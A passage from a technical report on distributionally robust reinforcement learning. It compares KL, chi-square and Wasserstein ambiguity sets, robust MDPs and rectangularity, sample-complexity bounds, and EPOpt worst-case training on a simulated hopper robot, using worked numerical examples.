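The adversary multiplies each probability by a factor that falls exponentially with the return. Unlike CVaR, this leaves some weight on every simulator. As Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control*, prove for a prior over unknown parameters, the worst average is

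max over λ ≥ 0 of −λδ − λ log E[ exp(−J(π, ξ)/λ) ], with ξ drawn from P.

This reduces a search over all distributions in the ball to a search over one number. At λ = 0, the expression is defined as the lowest return on the support of P.

For the fast gait and a radius of 0.2, the worst-case distribution reaches the radius when λ is about 1,733. The exponential factor is then exp(−1,000/1,733) = 0.562 for the heaviest torso and 0.223, 0.149, 0.133 and 0.125 for the others, in order of decreasing mass. Dividing each factor by their sum gives probabilities of 0.471, 0.187, 0.125, 0.111 and 0.105, under which the fast gait's average is about 2,139. The same calculation for the moderate gait gives λ = 482 and a worst average of about 2,489, so the moderate gait is the better choice at this radius.

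For a fixed λ, the formula is again the exponential criterion of risk-sensitive control, and risk aversion increases as λ falls. This criterion averages over simulators, whereas Jacobson's averages over noise within an episode.

A chi-square ball instead limits half the average squared change in the density ratio:

½ E[ (Q(ξ)/P(ξ) − 1)² ] ≤ δ, with ξ drawn from P.

The adversary's factors now fall linearly with the return, and the worst average is

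mean of J − √(2δ) × standard deviation of J,

as long as none of the resulting probabilities would be negative. The fast gait's returns have a standard deviation of 965 and the moderate gait's 293. With δ = 0.2, their worst averages are therefore 2,189 and 2,495, close to the figures for KL. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that this is no coincidence. For a small ball based on any smooth divergence of this type, the penalty is a constant times √δ times the standard deviation.

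They also describe a set that keeps the density ratio between a lower and an upper limit. If the limits are 1 − s and 1 − s + s/α, the worst average is (1 − s) times the mean plus s times the CVaR. This keeps simulators with high returns in the objective, whereas CVaR at level 0.5 excludes the better half of the simulators.

The ambiguity sets differ most in how they treat rare failures. In the earlier example, policy A loses its whole return of 3,000 in a rare regime of probability q, while policy B gives up 30 points in every regime to avoid that failure. B has the higher worst-case average return once the adversary can raise the regime's probability above 30/3,000 = 0.01. The table gives the setting at which this happens.

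| Probability of the regime under P | CVaR level must be below | KL radius must exceed | Chi-square radius must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.082 | 50 |

Protecting against a regime a thousand times rarer requires dividing α by a thousand or increasing the chi-square radius more than a thousandfold, but a sixfold increase in the KL radius is enough. At a radius of 0.1, a KL ball protects against both regimes, while a chi-square ball protects against only the more common one. This favours KL if the one-in-a-million regime is a real danger. If the regime is an artefact of an implausible simulator, training with the KL ball loses 30 points to avoid something that will not happen.

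### Parameters that P never samples

If P gives a simulator zero probability, the CVaR set's upper limit of 1/α times that probability is also zero. The KL and chi-square divergences are infinite for any Q that gives such a simulator positive probability, so no finite radius admits that Q. All three sets can therefore only reweight simulators that P already produces.

This limits training from samples even more, because a learner usually centres the ambiguity set on the simulators it has drawn. Increasing the set's radius then cannot add a rare regime that the batch missed.

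The Wasserstein distance does not have this restriction. It measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) gives the example of objects whose lengths are uniform on 0 to 1, 1 to 2 or 2 to 3 metres. The first distribution is closer to the second than to the third in Wasserstein distance, but its KL divergence from either is infinite because the ranges do not overlap.

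In the hopper example, suppose the fast gait collapses and returns only 100 at a torso mass of 9.5, which has zero probability under P. Moving the heaviest torso's probability of 0.2 from 9 to 9.5 gives a distribution at a Wasserstein distance of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from P, so a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 around P includes it. The fast gait's average return falls from 2,800 under P to 2,620 under this distribution.

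For computation, it is convenient to replace the radius by a price λ per unit of distance. The objective becomes

E[ min over ξ′ of ( J(π, ξ′) + λ d(ξ, ξ′) ) ], with ξ drawn from P,

where d is the distance between parameter values. The learner draws a simulator, moves its parameters in the direction that hurts the policy, and stops when further damage no longer justifies the price.

The engineer has to supply the distance d, including how much a unit of mass, for example, counts relative to a unit of friction. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) avoids this by letting an adversary choose simulator parameters while limiting the average distance between the next states that the altered and reference simulators produce. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes other methods, which put a ball around the next-state probabilities separately for each state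 and action.

A Wasserstein ball can also make the worst-case average cost infinite for every controller. In linear quadratic control, any fixed gain leaves some sufficiently extreme system unstable. If the parameters are unbounded, a ball of any positive radius contains a distribution that gives such a system a tiny probability, which is enough to make the average cost infinite. Besides the ball, the engineer still has to choose an uncertainty set Ξ that bounds the parameters.

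Ren and Majumdar tested DRAGEN, a Wasserstein method, on changes in images and object shapes, not in a robot's dynamics. DRAGEN trains one network to compress each image or shape into a short list of numbers, and a second to predict the policy's cost from those numbers. It then changes the numbers to raise the predicted cost, decodes them into new environments, and trains the policy on these too.

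In one task, a controller had to swing up a pendulum using a camera that faced images of handwritten digits. On unfamiliar handwriting, DRAGEN scored 0.002 to 0.087 higher in normalized reward, across seven digits, than a variant that changed the images' compressed representations at random. This is some evidence that the adversarial search itself helps, because both methods generate new images from the same kind of representation.

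They also ran three trained policies per method on a real arm that had to grasp 40 objects. DRAGEN's policies succeeded with 39, 39 and 38 objects, and those from domain randomization with 36 each. DRAGEN therefore had eight more successes in 120 attempts per method, with the same 40 objects used for every policy. The domain randomization baseline built its training objects by joining simple shapes at random, so the difference could equally come from DRAGEN's more realistic objects or from its objective.

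### Distributions over uncertain Markov decision processes

Xu and Mannor brought ambiguity sets over model parameters into sequential decision-making in 2010 with the distributionally robust Markov decision process. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines this as a process whose transition model is drawn from a distribution known only to lie in an ambiguity set. The best policy has the highest average return under the worst distribution in that set.

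*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes their approach as using nested parameter sets with different confidence levels. For example, an engineer might be 90 per cent sure that the torso mass is between 4.5 and 7.5, and certain that it is between 3 and 9. The worst distribution puts probability 0.9 on the worst mass in the inner range and 0.1 on the worst mass overall. With the five masses above, the fast gait scores 0.9 × 2,600 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 2,440 and the moderate gait scores 0.9 × 2,500 + 0.1 × 2,200 = 2,470. The engineer only has to make two probability statements instead of specifying a whole distribution.

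*Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (Yu and Xu, 2015) extended Xu and Mannor's method to sets that can be disjoint as well as nested. In simulations of machine replacement and path planning, the resulting policies outperformed certainty equivalence, worst-case design and Xu and Mannor's method. These methods are hard to apply to a robot. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) describes Xu and Mannor's algorithm as meant for small state and action spaces. The usual definition of the ambiguity set also treats the uncertainty in each state as independent of the uncertainty in other states, but a hopper's torso has the same mass in every state.

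Bayesian methods start from a posterior, the distribution over parameters that results from updating a prior on data. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) applies a risk measure such as CVaR to the posterior, and *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does so while the agent is still learning. By the duality above, using CVaR amounts to assuming that the posterior may understate the probability of any model by a factor of up to 1/α. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) instead maximizes the posterior average. Part of its argument is that this average is never below the worst case on the posterior's support.

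Blanchet and colleagues put a KL ball around the prior. Their adversary changes the prior once, before the episode starts, and leaves the dynamics for each parameter value unchanged. In their view, control methods whose adversary regains its full power at every moment are too pessimistic and very sensitive to the radius.

The test was a linear quadratic problem with an unknown drift and a deliberately wrong prior. Over 100 runs, the average shortfall relative to a controller given the true drift was 3.6 for certainty equivalence, with a standard deviation of 13.0. For the robust controller, it was 0.8, 1.2 and 1.3 at radii of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, with a standard deviation of 1.3 each time. The spread suggests that certainty equivalence occasionally failed badly and the robust controller did not. But the reported comparison has no controller trained on the plain average over the prior, and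 the smallest radius did best, so averaging over the prior may account for most of the gain.

The investment test does include that comparison. It used S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024 and measured the Sharpe ratio, the return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility.

| Method | Prior further from the data | Prior closer to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over the prior | 0.49 | 0.66 |
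| KL ball around the prior | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| Adversary renewed at every moment | −0.22 | −0.24 |

Certainty equivalence scored 0.02. The KL ball improved on the plain average with both priors, although each figure has a reported spread of about 0.3. The renewed adversary did worse than using no robustness. Because markets differ from robots, these results are evidence about the form of the objective, not about transfer from simulation.

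### Stationary ambiguity

Policies trained with a Bayesian posterior over dynamics become less conservative as data accumulate. In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the posterior converges to the true dynamics of the training environment and the policy becomes nearly optimal there. If that environment is a simulator, the policy becomes less conservative even though the gap between simulator and robot has not shrunk.

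In this report's terms, Gotoh and colleagues separate the penalty for doubting P from the penalty for doubting the noise model. The first is proportional to the standard deviation of J(π, ξ) over simulators, so it vanishes once ξ is known. The second depends on the spread of returns within each simulator, and more data about ξ does not remove it.

A similar loss of caution can occur within a single episode if the policy has memory. In *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026) study simulators that draw ξ once and keep it fixed, as domain randomization usually does. By the law of total variance, the expected remaining uncertainty about ξ cannot increase as the policy observes more. If different values of ξ produce distinguishable data, a theorem by Doob implies that the uncertainty disappears in the long run. The policy learns to rely on its estimate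 and loses its initial robustness. This is appropriate if ξ is constant, but not if it changes later.

Their remedy is to make the uncertainty stationary, so that its statistics don't depend on the time elapsed in the episode. In the simplest version, the simulator keeps ξ from one step to the next with probability 0.99 and otherwise redraws it from P. Old observations then provide little information about the current value, and the uncertainty never disappears. The policy also receives observations for a while before it has to act, so that uncertainty isn't unusually high when it starts acting. Here "ambiguity" means uncertainty about a hidden quantity, and the method uses no ambiguity set or adversary.

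Mueller and colleagues tested this on hedging, or trading a stock to offset the risk of a financial contract. The hidden parameter was the stock's volatility, and each episode had 64 steps, so about half the episodes contained no redraw. They trained one policy with fixed volatility and one with occasional redraws. The table gives a measure of tail risk, multiplied by 100; lower is better.

| Test | Trained with fixed volatility | Trained with redraws |
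|---|---|---|
| Simulator with fixed volatility | 10.31 | 10.33 |
| Simulator with redraws | 10.19 | 10.15 |
| Tested case most favourable to redraws | 16.42 | 14.94 |
| Tested case most favourable to fixed volatility | 5.42 | 5.93 |

On average the two policies perform almost identically, even in the simulator with redraws, because large changes are rare there. The fixed policy's weakness appears only in tests that set one volatility before trading and a different one during it, so an average over the training distribution would have hidden it.

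They then fitted the distribution to S&P 100 stocks from 2006 to 2015 and tested on the same stocks from 2016 to 2025. The policy trained with redraws had the lowest risk on six of the ten contract types. On the other four, all methods performed similarly, and the fixed policy did slightly better than the rest. In the 10% of periods with the largest changes in volatility, the policy trained with redraws again did best overall, while a standard formula with a moving estimate of volatility beat the fixed policy on five contracts.

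In a simple investment example, Mueller and colleagues show that a policy with near-minimal worst-case regret over fixed parameters must also specialize as the episode lengthens. This policy adapted poorly when the parameter changed. Maximizing the worst-case return avoided specialization, but the policy never invested if the range of possible drifts included zero.

The results apply to processes that the controller observes but cannot influence. Mueller and colleagues say the principle does not suit a robot in a new room, because the robot should explore and become more certain. A hopper also learns about its mass by moving. It could still face the same difficulty if it picked up a load halfway through an episode, but they did not test this. They also found that redrawing too often hurts performance, because the simulated process no longer resembles the real one even over short periods.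 They offer no general rule for choosing the distribution or the redraw probability.

### Choosing the radius

Researchers choose the size of an ambiguity set in different ways. Blanchet and colleagues chose the radius for their stock-market test by cross-validation, which requires data from the real system. Ren and Majumdar replaced the radius with a target increase in predicted cost for each altered environment, set at 20 per cent of the range of costs seen so far. They report that 20 per cent worked in all their experiments. *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (2025) derives a radius from the posterior so that the set covers the truth with high probability. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (2020) leaves a full study of the radius to future work.

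If P represents the frequencies of different machines, an engineer can estimate the radius from a sample. Suppose she measures 100 robots and finds 20 in each of the five mass classes. By the standard large-sample approximation, a KL ball of radius about 0.047 contains the true frequencies with 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 robots, the radius is about 0.0047.

This changes which gait the engineer gets. The moderate gait has the higher worst average at KL radii above about 0.015, and the fast gait has it below that. With 100 robots the engineer gets the moderate gait, and with 1,000 the fast one, which still does badly on the heaviest fifth of the machines. A radius based on data protects against errors in P, but the chosen policy can still fail on some machines when P is right. An engineer who cares about those machines needs a different reward or a fixed CVaR level α, which can express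 a preference that more data should not change.

The statistical argument fails for a single robot with one fixed mass, because the true distribution puts all its probability on that mass. With five equally likely classes, a KL ball contains this distribution only if its radius is at least log 5, or about 1.61. A ball that large contains every distribution on the five classes, so the objective becomes the worst case. With a continuous P, no finite radius is enough. The engineer can still use a smaller ball to express doubt about their beliefs, but can't claim that it probably contains the true distribution.

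Specifying a radius largely moves the guesswork rather than removing it. The engineer still has to guess P as the centre of the set, and now has to guess δ too. The type of set also matters, as the table for policies A and B shows, and a Wasserstein ball requires choosing a distance.

Still, the new guess can be easier to make than the old one. To choose between the fast and moderate gaits, the engineer only needs to know whether the radius exceeds 0.015. At that radius, the adversary raises the heaviest torso's probability from 0.20 to about 0.27. The engineer can judge whether an error of that size is plausible. If it clearly is, the moderate gait is the right choice, and it remains so for any larger radius. The policy's real average is also guaranteed to be at least the worst average found in training if the real distribution lies in the set, the simulators are accurate, and the optimization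 found the true minimum.

Before choosing a radius, the engineer can also calculate how much expected performance would be lost by making the policy more robust. Gotoh and colleagues recommend plotting expected performance against sensitivity to errors in the distribution. In their example, a seller must set a price without knowing exactly how demand responds to it. A price of $5 maximises expected revenue, at $12.50. By their formulas, lowering the price to $4 reduces expected revenue by 4 per cent and sensitivity to errors in the posterior by 36 per cent. Expected performance changes slowly near its maximum, so a small move towards robustness often reduces it only slightly.

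## Robust Markov decision processes: an adversary that acts at every step

An adversary that picks the worst distribution over simulators chooses once, before the episode begins. In a robust Markov decision process, or robust MDP, the adversary chooses again at every step. Choosing at every step makes the worst case far easier to compute, but lets the adversary create dynamics that no simulator in the family has.

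### The robust Bellman equation

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards r(s, a) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state s′ after taking action a in state s. In a robust MDP, the engineer knows only that these probabilities lie in some set. Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973, and much of the later work builds on two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

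They give every pair of state and action its own set U(s, a) of possible next-state distributions. Let v(s) be the highest return that a policy can guarantee from state s, with a discount factor γ per step. (This γ has nothing to do with the bound in H-infinity control.) Then

v(s) = max over a, min over p in U(s, a), of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′) ],

where the sum runs over next states. An ordinary MDP satisfies the same equation without the minimum. To solve it, one starts with any guess for v and repeatedly substitutes it into the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 it takes at most 459 rounds to reduce the error to a hundredth. The minimum inside each round is a small problem. If U(s, a) is a KL ball around a nominal distribution, meaning the engineer's best estimate, it again reduces to a search over one number.

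### One tilt for the episode, or a new tilt every step

A two-state example from Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, illustrates how much the adversary's extra choices can lower the return. The example can be pictured as a ball in a tray that tilts. The ball is at either the left or the right end, and it starts at the left. The policy has no decisions to make, and each step earns 1 if the ball stays where it is and 0 if it changes ends. The tilt θ is the probability that the ball will be at the left end after the next step, regardless of where it is now.

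If the adversary must keep one tilt for the whole episode, the expected return is

θ + γ/(1 − γ) × (θ² + (1 − θ)²).

The first term is the chance that the ball stays put in the first step. After that, the ball is at the left end with probability θ, independently at each step, so it stays put with probability θ² + (1 − θ)². With γ = 0.9, the lowest return is about 4.99, at a tilt of about 0.47, and the highest possible is 10.

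If an adversary can change the tilt, it sets θ to 0, then 1, then 0 again. The ball changes ends at every step, and the return is zero.

### Rectangularity

An uncertainty set is rectangular, or more precisely s-rectangular, if the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in any other. Taking the transitions out of some states from one model in the set and the rest from another then always gives a model that is also in the set. The set is (s, a)-rectangular if the choices for different actions in the same state are also independent, as with the sets U(s, a) above. If the set is only s-rectangular, the best policy may have to choose its actions at random.

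The tray's uncertainty set is not rectangular, because one tilt governs both ends. The robust Bellman equation nevertheless takes the minimum separately in each state, using θ = 0 at the left end and θ = 1 at the right, which gives a value of zero. That value is correct only if the adversary can change the tilt from step to step.

If the set is rectangular, the discrepancy disappears for policies without memory. The set then includes the model "tilt right at the left end and left at the right end", so an adversary with only one choice could pick that model at the start. Grand-Clément proves more generally that, against a policy without memory, an adversary that sees the current state and chooses at every step does exactly as much damage as one that chooses once from the smallest rectangular set containing the original set.

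### Dynamics that no simulator in the family has

A shared friction coefficient violates rectangularity in the same way as the tilt. Suppose the hopper can slip when it pushes off from slippery ground and catch its toe on rough ground as the leg swings forward. In an invented example, as friction rises from its lowest to its highest value, a fast gait's probability of slipping in a stride falls linearly from 10 per cent to zero, while its probability of catching its toe rises linearly from zero to 10 per cent.

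With any fixed friction, the fast gait falls in about 10 per cent of strides and lasts about ten strides. The per-step adversary makes the ground slippery for every push-off and rough for every swing, so the gait falls in 19 per cent of strides and lasts about five. A cautious gait falls in 15 per cent of strides whatever the friction and lasts between six and seven, so the rectangular method prefers it, even though it is worse than the fast gait in every simulator in the family. Domain randomization and worst-case training with fixed parameters would never choose the cautious gait if they were optimized exactly.

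A family with ten friction values has ten simulators. If friction matters in 100 states, the smallest rectangular set containing those simulators can have up to 10¹⁰⁰ models.

The per-step adversary also removes the benefit of memory. In Grand-Clément's version of the earlier machine with two commands, only one of which works, the policy picks a command every second step. With γ = 0.9, picking at random each time guarantees a return of 2.37. A policy that remembers the result of its first attempt guarantees 4.29 if the same command keeps working. But if the adversary can switch the working command, no policy guarantees more than picking at random. Under a robust MDP objective, a policy therefore gains nothing by first identifying its machine and then adapting to it, which is how Chen and colleagues' reference policies achieve a small gap.

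This caution is useful if the real dynamics do change. A floor can have wet patches, and a leg that flexes more in some postures than in others behaves as if its parameters depended on its state. A rectangular set may contain such dynamics when the original family does not. But the engineer also gets protection against a great many physically impossible models, and the minimum gives these the same weight as the possible ones.

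### What is hard without rectangularity

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that finding the best robust policy is strongly NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, and gave an efficient algorithm for s-rectangular ones. Even computing the worst case of a given policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof in which the adversary sets the probabilities of moving between cities on a road map, and the policy earns 1 whenever it is in the home city. The probabilities of arriving in each city must also sum to 1, so the adversary cannot choose the probabilities for each city independently. The adversary can push the return down to a certain value only if some route visits every city exactly once before returning home, and deciding whether such a route exists is a classic hard problem.

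A family with one or two physical parameters avoids this difficulty, because an engineer can run the policy over a grid of values. Finding the best policy is still hard in general. Grand-Clément notes that even with just two known transition models, maximizing the lower of the two returns is NP-hard if the policy may use memory. Maximizing their average is also NP-hard. Domain randomization therefore has no computational advantage over fixed-parameter worst-case training in this respect, and both depend on approximate methods.

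Some uncertainty sets link the transition probabilities of different states and still permit efficient computation. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write every next-state distribution as a mix of a few shared distributions, or factors, with known weights. If the adversary chooses each factor independently, the best robust policy can be computed efficiently and needs no randomization. In two numerical examples, this policy had higher worst-case and nominal rewards than the policy for an s-rectangular set. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines factor-based and s-rectangular sets, so that only some states share factors.

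Friction fits this model poorly because a factor is the same distribution over next states wherever the robot is, while friction changes the next state relative to the current one. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Liu and Xu, 2025) comes closer. For example, an engineer could take a low-friction simulator and a high-friction one, and assume that the real robot follows a mix of their predictions with unknown weights. This excludes transitions that no mix of the two could produce. However, the adversary can choose the weights separately for each state and action, so the ground can still be slippery at push-off and rough during the swing.

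### How much data robustness costs

So far, the nominal model has been given. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) study how many samples a learner needs when it must estimate that model. The learner can sample the next state as often as needed for any state and action. It must find a policy whose worst-case return over an (s, a)-rectangular set of radius σ is within ε of the best possible. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the required numbers of samples are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms.

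| Problem | Samples needed | Relative to an ordinary MDP at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1 |
| Total variation ball, σ = 0.2 | SA / ((1 − γ)²σε²) | 1/20 |
| Chi-square ball, σ = 1 | SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 100 |

Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. Robustness in this sense never needs more data than ordinary learning, and with a large radius it needs less. With a radius of σ = 0.2, the adversary can send the system from any state to its worst state with probability 0.2 at every step. Planning more than about five steps ahead then helps little, so the learner can use a less accurate model, which takes less data to estimate. For a hopper, this adversary amounts to sudden falls from any posture, which no value of mass or friction would cause.

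A chi-square ball limits Σ (p − p₀)²/p₀, where p₀ is the nominal distribution. It excludes next states that the nominal model never produces, but with radius σ = 1 it can raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The learner therefore has to estimate transitions that it rarely samples, which is the same difficulty that rare regimes cause, but within single steps.

These samples take computing time if the nominal model is a simulator, but they require physical trials if it is a real machine, and nobody can place a real hopper in whatever state they choose.

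*Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) drops the assumption that the learner can choose where to sample. The learner runs episodes of H steps in one training environment and must learn a policy for the worst environment in the set. For chi-square balls, the paper's algorithm needs about H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε² steps, and the paper proves that no algorithm can do much better. The bound it quotes for ordinary online learning works out to H⁴SA/ε². With episodes of 100 steps and σ = 1, robust learning therefore takes about 200 times as many steps, ignoring constants.

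For KL balls, the requirement is less clear. Ghosh and colleagues describe their algorithm as matching the lower bound except in its dependence on H, but that dependence includes a factor of exp(2H²) that the lower bound lacks. At H = 10 this factor is about 10⁸⁷, so the true requirement could lie almost anywhere between the two bounds.

All these requirements grow in proportion to the number of states. The simulated hopper has eleven or twelve observation variables, depending on the version, and dividing each into ten levels would give at least 10¹¹ states. Linear models avoid this by describing all transitions with d features. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every next-state distribution is a mix of d unknown distributions with known weights, and lets the adversary alter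 each of those d distributions within a total variation ball. After K episodes, its algorithm's average shortfall is of order d²H²/√K, regardless of the number of states. This guarantee is still weak in practice, because with d = 10 and H = 100, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most a tenth of the maximum return takes about ten billion episodes if the hidden constant is 1.

For learning from recorded data, Liu and Xu prove a bound of order dH²C/√K on the shortfall with total variation, where C is larger when the recordings seldom cover what the best robust policy would do. Their bound for KL again contains an exponential in H.

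### Tests beyond small problems

The experiments accompanying these theorems are small. Ghosh and colleagues used the Gambler's problem, in which a player stakes money to reach a target sum, and Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a slippery grid. Gu and colleagues used a simulated MDP built to be linear.

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) write in *RRLS* that such theoretical methods generally do not lead directly to algorithms that scale to complex benchmarks. Their suite has six simulated control tasks, including the hopper, and varies up to three physical parameters in each. They point out that these uncertainty sets are not rectangular. The algorithms that run on such tasks replace the exact minimum with an adversary trained by gradient steps, and this training may settle at a point that does not solve the game. Some of these adversaries change the dynamics at every step during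 training, but Zouitine and colleagues test the resulting policies with fixed parameters.

### A penalty in place of a set

A regularized robust MDP has no uncertainty set. The adversary may choose any next-state distribution but pays λ for each unit of divergence D from the nominal one:

v(s) = max over a, min over p, of [ r(s, a) + γ ( Σ p(s′) v(s′) + λ D(p‖p₀) ) ].

H-infinity control charges its opponent for disturbance energy in the same way. The minimum now has a closed form for common divergences. For KL, the inner bracket becomes

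−λ log Σ p₀(s′) exp(−v(s′)/λ),

which is the exponential criterion of risk-sensitive control applied to a single step. For total variation, one replaces the value of every next state by at most λ more than the lowest value, and takes the ordinary average.

Suppose a step leaves the hopper upright with probability 0.99, for a value of 100, and fallen otherwise, for a value of 0. The ordinary average is 99. The penalized averages are:

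| λ | KL penalty | Total variation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| 50 | 96.9 | 49.5 |
| 20 | 81.9 | 19.8 |
| 10 | 46.0 | 9.9 |

With total variation, the adversary makes the hopper certain to fall when λ is below 100 and leaves the model unchanged when λ is above 100. With KL, the probability of a fall rises gradually as λ decreases. In both cases λ has the units of the return, so an engineer who rescales the rewards must also rescale λ.

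A radius gives the adversary the same allowance in every state, while a penalty lets it deviate most where this does the most damage. With a penalty, the policy's real return is at least v minus λ times the expected total divergence along the trajectory, discounted like the rewards. This holds whatever the real transition probabilities are, so the engineer does not have to assume that the real machine lies inside a particular set. The algorithm of Gu and colleagues handles both hard sets and penalties. It also has a separate penalty that keeps the learned policy close to a reference policy, such as an existing one known to be safe.

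Even with the penalty, the adversary can choose the dynamics in each state independently. The penalty applies to each step separately, so the adversary can still make the ground slippery for the push-off and rough for the swing.

Physics simulators pose a further problem for both hard sets and penalties. Many are deterministic, so a given state and torque always lead to the same next state, and a slightly heavier torso leads to a slightly different one. However small the difference in mass, the KL divergence between the two predictions is infinite and their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation b to each predicted quantity makes the KL divergence finite. A shift of size x in one quantity then adds x²/(2b²) to the divergence, so halving b makes the same error in mass count four times as much against the adversary's limit or penalty.

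## Training on the worst simulated cases: EPOpt and its successors

The exact methods described so far do not extend to a neural network policy on a hopping robot. EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues published in 2016, prepares such a policy for bad cases more directly, by simulating many episodes and learning only from the worst of them. It made the simulated hopper much more reliable in difficult settings. But training this way is slow and sometimes fails to improve the policy, and later methods try to fix this.

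### The algorithm

EPOpt starts with a training distribution P, a fraction ε and an initial policy. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw N sets of simulator parameters from P. Rajeswaran and colleagues used N = 240.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in each of these simulators and record the returns.
3. Find the return Q that separates the lowest fraction ε of the episodes from the others, and discard every episode above it.
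4. Update the policy using only the remaining episodes.

With ε = 0.1, each update uses 24 of the 240 episodes. Step 4 can use any policy gradient method, meaning one that makes actions more likely if they led to higher returns than expected. Rajeswaran and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far one update can change the policy. TRPO did significantly better than REINFORCE, the most basic policy gradient method.

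Starting with a small ε made learning unstable. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest that penalizing poor episodes discourages the exploration needed to find good ones. In the main experiments, they therefore trained for 100 iterations with ε = 1, which is ordinary domain randomization, and then for 100 more at the target value. At ε = 0.1, the second phase simulates 24,000 episodes and uses 2,400 of them for training.

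### Ranking simulators or ranking episodes

EPOpt's stated objective is a CVaR over simulators, but the algorithm ranks single episodes. It runs only one episode per simulator, so the ranking doesn't separate low returns caused by bad parameters from those caused by chance.

Suppose a gait always returns 2,000 in the hardest tenth of simulators. In the others it returns 3,000, except in one episode out of ten, when it stumbles and returns 500. The hard simulators have the lowest mean return, 2,000 against 2,750, so at ε = 0.1 the objective depends on them alone. But a batch of 240 episodes contains about 22 stumbles, which have the lowest returns, so EPOpt keeps those and only about two episodes from the hard simulators.

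In effect, the algorithm maximizes the CVaR of single-episode returns, which is 650 in this example rather than 2,000. For a given policy, this CVaR is never higher than the CVaR over simulators, because averaging within each simulator removes some of the randomness between episodes. EPOpt is therefore more cautious than its stated objective, and part of that caution is unrelated to uncertainty about the physics. On the hopper, the difference was probably small by the end of training, since in a fixed simulator with varying starting positions, the 10th percentile of the ε = 0.1 policy's returns was almost the same as its mean.

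Ranking episodes also complicates the policy gradient. For each episode it keeps, with return R, the learner changes the policy's weights in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log(probability of the actions taken),

where b is a baseline. When the objective is the mean return over all episodes, the choice of b affects only the noise in the update. When the learner keeps only the worst episodes, b has to equal the cut-off Q, or the update is biased.

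A small example shows how large the bias can be. At the start of each episode, a policy picks a risky gait with probability 0.2 and a safe gait otherwise. The risky gait returns 1,000 and the safe one 2,500. With ε = 0.5, 40 per cent of the kept episodes use the risky gait and 60 per cent the safe one. The average change in the log-odds of picking the risky gait is then proportional to

0.4 × 0.8 × (1,000 − b) − 0.6 × 0.2 × (2,500 − b) = 20 − 0.2b.

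With b at the cut-off of 2,500, this is −480, and the policy moves away from the risky gait. Without a baseline it is +20, and the policy becomes riskier. With b at 1,900, the average of the kept returns, it is −360, which has the right sign but is a quarter too small in magnitude. EPOpt's baseline is closest to this last case, because it is a simple prediction of return fitted to the kept episodes. When Rajeswaran and colleagues removed the baseline, the hopper's performance dropped quickly after the switch to ε = 0.1.

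In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) prove that the bias disappears if the learner ranks tasks, such as simulators, by their mean return. When episodes are ranked individually, changing the policy changes the probability of each episode, so the kept episodes no longer make up exactly a fraction ε. The probability of drawing a particular simulator does not depend on the policy, so any baseline is acceptable when simulators are ranked instead. The paper's CVaR-ML algorithm runs several episodes per task, averages their returns, and trains on every episode from the worst tasks, including the successful ones. But with ten episodes per simulator, for example, 240 episodes cover only 24 simulators, and the worst tenth is two or three. Despite its unbiased gradient, CVaR-ML failed to learn at all on the paper's continuous-control tasks.

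### The hopper experiments

For the main experiment, Rajeswaran and colleagues varied four parameters of the hopper, each with a Gaussian distribution between fixed limits.

| Parameter | Range | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso mass | 3 to 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Ground friction | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Joint damping | 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Joint inertia | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

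Extreme values are rare under this distribution. Torso masses above 8.4 make up a tenth of the range but only about 3 per cent of the draws. The tests used a grid of parameter values, which gave the extremes more weight than they had in training.

| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simulator at the mean parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
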